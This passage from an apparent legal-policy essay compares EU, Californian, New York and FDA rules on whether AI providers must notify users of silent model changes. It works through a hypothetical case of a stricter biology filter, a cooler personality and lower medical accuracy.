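Most current rules wouldn't require a provider to show the owner of the small firm a specific notice about dismissal. Laws on AI mostly require developers to document their models for regulators, business customers or the general public. The clearest duty to tell individual users comes from a European consumer law of 2019, which wouldn't help the owner because she uses the chatbot for her business.

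| Rule | Who must tell whom | Which changes | When and how | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Content Directive, Article 19 | A trader tells each consumer | Changes beyond those that keep the service as promised | Clearly, and in advance if the harm is more than minor | Covers contracts made since 1 January 2022 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A provider tells professional users | Changes planned at the first assessment | In the instructions for use | Originally due in August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |
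| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A developer tells the EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model | Changes that make the documentation outdated | In updated documents | Covers new models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A developer tells the public | New or "substantially modified" frontier models | In a web report, by the day of release | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A developer tells the public | The same | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
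| FDA guidance on AI devices | A manufacturer tells the device's users | Changes under a plan the FDA has authorised | In updated labelling | Non-binding; current version from August 2025 |

### A consumer's right to hear about changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, covers contracts between traders and consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. It can also cover a free chatbot if the consumer gives the trader more personal data than it needs to provide the service.

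Article 19 covers services provided over a period of time. It doesn't restrict changes that keep the service as the contract promised, such as security fixes. A trader may make other changes only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the trader informs the consumer "in a clear and comprehensible manner". The duty to inform has no minimum threshold, so it covers improvements and small changes too.

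The conditions are stricter if a change causes more than minor harm to the consumer's access to or use of the service. The trader must then describe the change and its timing reasonably in advance on a durable medium, which means something the consumer can keep, such as an email. A pop-up that disappears once dismissed wouldn't qualify. The trader must also explain in the message that the consumer can end the contract free of charge.

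Consumers have 30 days to do so, starting when they receive the message or when the model changes, whichever is later. If the message arrives on 1 June and the model changes on 15 June, the consumer has until 15 July. If the provider changes the model without sending a message, the 30 days arguably never begin.

Consumers lose the right to leave if the trader lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract. This gives providers a legal reason to keep old versions available, as many #keep4o protesters wanted.

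The directive gives no figure for "minor", but recital 75, in its explanatory preamble, calls for an objective test based on the service's purpose and the features normal for its type. One user's attachment or unusual habit therefore probably matters little, unless the provider sold the product for that use. The European Union also intended to fully harmonise its rules on such changes, which leaves member states little room to write a stricter test for chatbots.

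### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 uses the term "substantial modification" mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It means a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the provider must assess the system again. It must also give professional users, such as hospitals, instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and any changes planned in advance. These instructions would not go to a hospital's patients.

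An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. The Act requires its provider to make clear that people are talking to an AI, but not that the AI has changed.

Developers of the general-purpose models behind chatbots must keep two sets of documents up to date. One is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the other is for companies that build on them. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice agree to update the documents when relevant details change and to keep earlier versions. They are encouraged to consider publishing the information but don't have to.

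Abraham and Bucknall's objection to undefined terms also applies to "relevant" details. The Commission's guidelines do give an indicative threshold for "substantial modification", based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training of a model. Editing a system prompt involves no training, however much it changes the model's answers.

### Public reports in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies that train frontier models, which both laws define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers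 with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They can put all this in a model card.

The list doesn't include accuracy or any comparison with the previous version. A developer could therefore publish a complete report on a new model without revealing that it had become worse at employment law.

California largely lets companies decide what "substantially modified" means. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must also publish and justify any "material modification" of the framework within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define this phrase either.

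A separate California law requires developers to post information about their training data before each "substantial modification" of a generative AI system. That law does define the term, as an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, but "materially" is no clearer than "substantial".

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires nearly the same report and also leaves developers to explain what they count as substantial. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

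New York will also require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours. These incidents include catastrophic harm and injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. A rise in wrong answers about medicine wouldn't normally count. The reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law. But the office can consider further publication requirements, so New York may be able to clarify the duty without passing another law.

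Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act does not cover companies that only host or build on other developers' models. These companies can also change a model's behaviour. For example, a host can store a model's weights with less numerical precision, which may affect its answers. The Act would not require a company that only hosts models to tell anyone about this change. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses the precision at which it runs one of OpenAI's downloadable models, while Groq does not for the same model.

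### Changes agreed in advance for medical devices

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers AI software that legally counts as a medical device. Whether software counts depends on what its manufacturer intends it for, so a general chatbot that answers health questions usually falls outside the guidance.

Manufacturers generally need a new FDA review before they make a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. They can get approval in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes they expect to make, the tests each one must pass and the risks involved. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. In an earlier edition of its guidance, the FDA treated failing to meet the preset performance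 criteria as a departure from the plan, which would probably require a new application.

The earlier edition also recommended that the label warn users that updates may alter the device's performance, inputs or use. It recommended that, after an update, the label describe the change, summarise current performance and explain how users will learn of changes, for example through a version history. According to Knobbe Martens, the current edition still recommends that manufacturers describe the changes they have made.

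The guidance isn't legally binding. But the U.S. Code lets the government require a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

### Three silent changes

Suppose a provider makes three changes to a chatbot without announcing them or renaming it. It tightens a safety filter, which now sends most biology questions to a weaker model. It also retrains the main model to be less warm, and this lowers the model's accuracy on medical questions from 92% to 89%.

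| Change | Individual consumers in the EU | Public report in California or New York |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter biology filter | Clear notice, and probably advance notice for people who use it for biology | Probably not, because the model itself is the same |
| Less warm personality | Clear notice; advance notice is likely for a companion app and doubtful for a general assistant | Only if the developer considers the retraining substantial |
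| Lower medical accuracy | Clear notice; advance notice depends on what counts as minor | Only if the developer considers the retraining substantial |

These are interpretations of the legal texts, and a court could disagree. In the EU, the provider might also have to update its documents for the AI Office and for business customers, but neither set goes to the chatbot's users.

EU consumer law is most demanding when a filter becomes stricter, because users such as biology students then get less from the service, while the American state laws matter more when a filter becomes weaker. Under those state laws, a large developer must follow its own safety framework and must not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If its framework relies on a filter against biological weapons, quietly removing that filter could break both rules, even if the developer owed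 no new transparency report.

Article 19 also has no explicit exception for emergencies. A provider that discovers people using its model to plan an attack can't wait several weeks before tightening a filter. It could argue that the change was necessary to keep the service as the contract promised, but the strength of that argument depends on what the contract says about safety.

A model's personality matters legally if it is a main feature of the product. Someone who pays for a general assistant still gets answers after it becomes more reserved, so a court might well consider the harm minor. A companion app sells the relationship itself, so when Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in 2023, there was a strong case that it owed advance notice to European customers with recent contracts. The American reports have no entry for personality, so a developer could publish a report without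 mentioning that the model's personality had changed.

**The fall in medical accuracy** is the hardest of the three to judge. A consumer who asks 50 medical questions a year would get 1.5 more wrong answers on average (50 × 0.03). That may seem minor if a court counts errors, but less so if one of them concerns a drug dose. Article 19 leaves open whether better answers on other subjects could make up for the loss. The provider may not know that accuracy fell, because none of these rules clearly requires it to compare the old and new versions on medical questions.

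Under the FDA's approach to medical devices, the manufacturer and the regulator agree on a plan for an update before anyone knows how it will turn out. If the plan required at least 90% accuracy, an update that lowered accuracy from 92% to 89% would break it. A fall to 91% would be allowed, but the manufacturer should still update its summary of the device's performance.

### Who can enforce the duties

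A consumer can use Article 19 directly by ending the contract, but this helps only if another service is better. She also has to discover the change first, which the face-matching study suggests is difficult.

California's attorney general enforces SB 53 (Clifford Chance, 2025). *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (California Legislature, 2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large developers, for example if they fail to publish a required document. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It creates no right for users to sue, and the state can't penalise anyone under it before 2027.

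Enforcement on other matters can also lead a provider to change a model without telling users. Italy's order against Luka, the owner of Replika, had this effect, although it was not about what Luka should tell its customers.

### Whether to create a specific duty

The case for a specific duty rests on gaps in existing law. The state laws focus on catastrophes, but most users are far more likely to suffer from an ordinary wrong answer. The documents required by the AI Act go to regulators and companies. Article 19 covers ordinary users but not small firms, and it was not written for models whose providers may not know what an update has changed.

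New York's legislators argued for mandatory reports because some developers don't voluntarily provide consistent and sufficient information. They were writing about catastrophic risk, but providers' patchy records on changes in behaviour support the same argument for mandatory reports on reliability.

Apart from the cost to providers, the main objection to a legal duty to notify users is that it could produce bad notices. A company fined for each change it fails to announce, but not for announcing too much, will tend to announce everything in vague terms. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a public log of all changes and direct notices only for measured declines in performance on important tasks.

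A duty based on what the provider knows would also discourage the testing that useful notices depend on. A company that tested its model on medical questions and found a decline would have to tell users, but it could avoid that duty by not testing. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to specify some of the tasks that every provider must test before and after an update.

Outsiders would also need to be able to check the results. Abraham and Bucknall therefore pair their three triggers for disclosure with a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers who test models in good faith, even if the provider's terms forbid testing. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, work non-commercially and notify the provider. Without it, a provider could report that medical accuracy was unchanged and use its terms of service to stop anyone from checking.
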